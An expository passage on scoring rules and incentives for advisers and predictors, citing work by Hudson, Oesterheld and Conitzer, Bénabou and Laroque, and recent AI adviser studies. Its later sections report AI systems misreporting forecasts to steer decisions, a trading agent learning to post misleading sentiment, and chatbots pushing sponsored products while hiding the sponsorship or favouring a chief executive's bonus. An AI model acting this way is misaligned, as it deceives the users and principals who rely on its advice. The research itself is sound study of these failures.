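Suppose the company runs the campaign with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Without the division, the adviser still does better by hiding A, with an expected loss of 0.14 compared with 0.23 for honesty. With the division, each campaign's score counts fully on average, however rarely the company runs it. The adviser's expected loss is then 0.33 if it is honest and 0.63 if it reports A as 0.05. Unlike the bonus for success, this method also gives the adviser a reason to forecast B accurately.

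To keep the adviser honest, the company runs the worse campaign 10% of the time, which lowers its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.55. It could run the worse campaign only 1% of the time, but it would then have to multiply that campaign's score by 100, and the adviser's pay would depend heavily on rare events. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people often cannot commit to taking a really bad action at random, and may not know exactly how likely they are to choose each action. Training an AI model with very small probabilities would also require very large amounts of data.

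Some forms of randomness don't help in a market. In one of Chen and Kash's examples, the company chooses each campaign with a probability proportional to its forecast. A trader who finds correct forecasts of 0.8 and 0.7 then gains by changing both to 0.75, so the company can no longer use the forecasts to see which campaign is better.

### A share in the result

The bonus for success gives the adviser a stake in the company's result. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that such a stake is essentially unavoidable if the principal always follows the recommendation and wants a rule that works whatever the adviser might know. Any rule under which bad advice never pays better than good advice amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the principal's project. Each share pays in proportion to how well the project turns out for the principal. The number of shares can't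 be negative, but it can be zero, in which case the adviser has no incentive to give good or bad advice.

Othman and Sandholm's rule is a sale of this kind. An adviser that reports *r* receives 2*r* shares for a total price of *r*², and each share pays 1 if the campaign succeeds. The price per share starts near zero and rises steadily to *r*. An adviser that believes the probability of success is 0.6 buys 1.2 shares for 0.36 and expects them to pay 0.72. It stops there because any more would cost over 0.6 per share, which is more than it expects a share to pay. The size of its purchase reveals its belief, which a gift of shares would not.

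The stake can be tiny unless the adviser has another interest in the decision, which the stake must then outweigh. Suppose the adviser owns shares that pay 1 on success and also receives a commission of 5 if the company runs B. Recommending B lowers the expected value of each share by 0.5, so the adviser will recommend A only if it owns more than 10 shares.

Disclosure affects such a stake differently from trading profit. An adviser with 100 shares expects them to pay a total of 60 if the company runs A and 10 if it runs B, so the adviser gains when the company believes its advice. A trader profits from a wrong price at the expense of whoever takes the other side. If outside investors expected the company to run B and sold shares at 0.10 each, an adviser free to trade with them would want to buy before recommending A.

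An adviser that could bet on failure might never recommend A, because a hundred contracts that each pay 1 if the campaign fails are worth 90 on average under B but only 40 under A. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their result to groups of experts and conclude that no expert should be able to profit from the project's failure. The principal can avoid this restriction if it knows in advance what kind of evidence each expert has. For example, if one expert is certain to know the best action, the principal can follow that expert and use the Brier score to pay a second expert for predicting the result, since the second has no influence over the choice.

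Shares also limit what the principal can learn. The principal can reward an accurate estimate of the recommended action's expected value, but not of other quantities, such as how widely the results might vary, because that reward would draw the adviser towards actions whose variation is easy to predict. The principal also has to pay experts whose evidence turns out to be useless, and to put a value on every possible outcome. Hudson regards that valuation as a serious obstacle for AI advisers, because people find it hard to specify everything they care about. The method can also fail if an outcome changes the principal's values or its ability to report them.

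### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can affect the event it predicts even when nobody asked for a recommendation. A forecast of inflation can change what people buy, and a forecast of crime can change where police patrol. Researchers call this performative prediction.

In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right, because any figure above 70% makes the true risk 20% and any other figure makes it 90%. A forecast of exactly 70% leaves the patient without extra care and has an expected Brier loss of 0.13, while a forecast of 71% gets the patient that care but has an expected loss of 0.42. The 70% forecast therefore has the best expected score, even though it leads to the higher death rate.

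The unit could instead ask for one forecast with extra care and one without. The predictor would then be in the same position as the adviser with two campaigns. Deaths without extra care are easier to predict than survival with it, so the predictor would gain by claiming that extra care harms patients.

A model trained only to predict past cases is not rewarded for steering decisions. Hudson suggests that it might still learn to steer them if it chose its forecasts by searching for the highest expected score, or if developers or customers kept whichever models scored best in use.

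His remedy is to ask at least two predictors and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. An easily predicted action raises all their scores equally, so no predictor gains by making the principal choose it. In one version, the principal judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives it, then takes the action that looks best. The table applies this to the two campaigns, using the Brier score and assuming the rival predictor reports honestly.

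| Predictor's report | Campaign run | Predictor's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 0 |
| A as 0.05 | A | −0.30 |
| B as 0.90 | B | −0.64 |

If both predictors hid A, either could gain 0.30 by revealing its true chance. Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium and that the principal takes its preferred action in every equilibrium. He also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can achieve this without a random choice. Unlike shares, these scores do not require the principal to put a value on each outcome.

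The proof assumes that all the predictors know the same things. If they don't, a predictor can sometimes expect to earn more by misreporting. Suppose two predictors both know that A's chance is 0.8, but one knows that B's is 0.75 while the other believes it is 0.3. The better-informed predictor can report 0.81 for B and expect to earn about 0.20, like the trader in the stuck market. If it reported honestly, the principal would choose A and the predictor would earn nothing.

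Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated principal usually chose actions that looked good according to the forecasts. He deliberately let training reward the predictor for influencing that choice. Without zero-sum scoring, the predictor became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions, and the principal's results levelled off early. With zero-sum scoring, both overall accuracy and the principal's results kept improving.

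He then compared ways of retraining predictors that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Making two slightly different versions of a predictor compete reduced the manipulation faster and further than just removing the reward for influence. The versions disagreed only mildly, because they differed only in which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. The experiment does not show what would happen if one predictor had important evidence that the other lacked.

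### Advisers who also trade

An adviser who can trade may profit from what others believe. In 1992 the economists Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque modelled an insider, such as an executive or a financial journalist, who makes public statements about an asset and trades on the market's reaction. The public does not know whether the insider is always honest or lies when lying is profitable. Even honest insiders are sometimes wrong, because their private information is imperfect.

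An example shows why the noise matters. Suppose a contract pays 1 if a company's results are good. The prior probability of good results is 0.5, and the insider's signal is right 80% of the time. The public thinks the insider is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that a dishonest insider would lie half the time. If the insider announces good news, the price rises to 0.65. A dishonest insider whose signal was good can then buy contracts worth 0.80 at that price and gain 0.15 on each. If its signal was bad, it can sell contracts worth 0.20 at the same price and gain 0.45 on each.

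The public lowers its estimate of the probability that the insider is honest from 0.50 to 0.29 if the announcement proves wrong, and raises it to 0.62 if the announcement proves right. On average, the estimate falls to 0.35 after a lie and rises to 0.55 after a truthful report. If the insider's signal were perfect, a single wrong announcement would reduce the estimate to zero.

The insider can therefore mislead people when the immediate profit is large and tell the truth at other times to rebuild trust. Bénabou and Laroque show that the insider can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being certain that it lies. They conclude that the law may need to restrict trading by insiders whose honesty is hard to check. Their insider differs from a short seller who publishes checkable evidence, and from a bluffing trader, who loses money at first.

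Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a trading program a similar opportunity. The program traded in a simulated market built from real Nasdaq orders and learned by reinforcement from changes in the value of its portfolio. At each step it chose how many shares to trade and how positive or negative to sound about the company. A small language model, Llama 3.2, then wrote a social media post in that tone. Another trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood.

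The program learned to raise its profit by manipulating the tone of its posts. Nobody had told it to mislead, but manipulation was easy to find because tone was one of only two things it controlled. The trader that read the posts followed a fixed rule and could not learn to distrust them. Byrd's experiment therefore shows that training on profit can produce misleading statements when listeners are too trusting, but it doesn't test how a program would manage its reputation among listeners who learn.

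### AI advisers and other people's money

Recent tests of AI advisers mostly involve a company or manager who stands to gain from the advice. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 language models to help users choose flights. The company running the assistant earned a commission from some airlines, and its instructions encouraged but did not require the model to favour them. When the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other option, 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time.

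Among the newer models, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

The models seldom lied about a flight's features and were much more likely to leave something out. In 89% of cases, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to do so in 98% of cases, although it recommended the expensive flight less often than most models. So a model may conceal a conflict of interest even if it usually chooses well for the user.

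A user can sometimes undo the bias by wording the request differently. In a replication with twelve models, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a user prompt of about thirty tokens (short pieces of text) removed every model's preference for sponsored products, except for products that would harm the user. In Wu and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory loan 71% of the time when a user's request made it relevant.

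These models were following a company's stated preference. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) looked for bias without that instruction. They asked eight older models, which were told to be objective, whether a fictional company should fund research or marketing. A document in the prompt showed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if this year's operating income reached a target. Cutting the spending would raise that income but reduce later revenue. Two sentences in the instructions determined whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

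When the company was about to miss the target, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget than when it was on course. The increase was 4.3 points for models reporting to the auditor. This difference is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about 6.5% of the time. A follow-up with four of the models gave a clearer result. The supervisor was always the chief executive, and the recommended cuts rose by 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and by 4.2 points when it was another executive's.

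Three of the eight models showed no significant increase when they reported to the chief executive. None of the models stood to earn anything, so the experiment cannot show what a model would do if training rewarded it for the bonus. It does show that removing an adviser's own financial interest may not be enough if the adviser favours the interests of the person it reports to. General warnings about conflicts of interest did not eliminate the effect.
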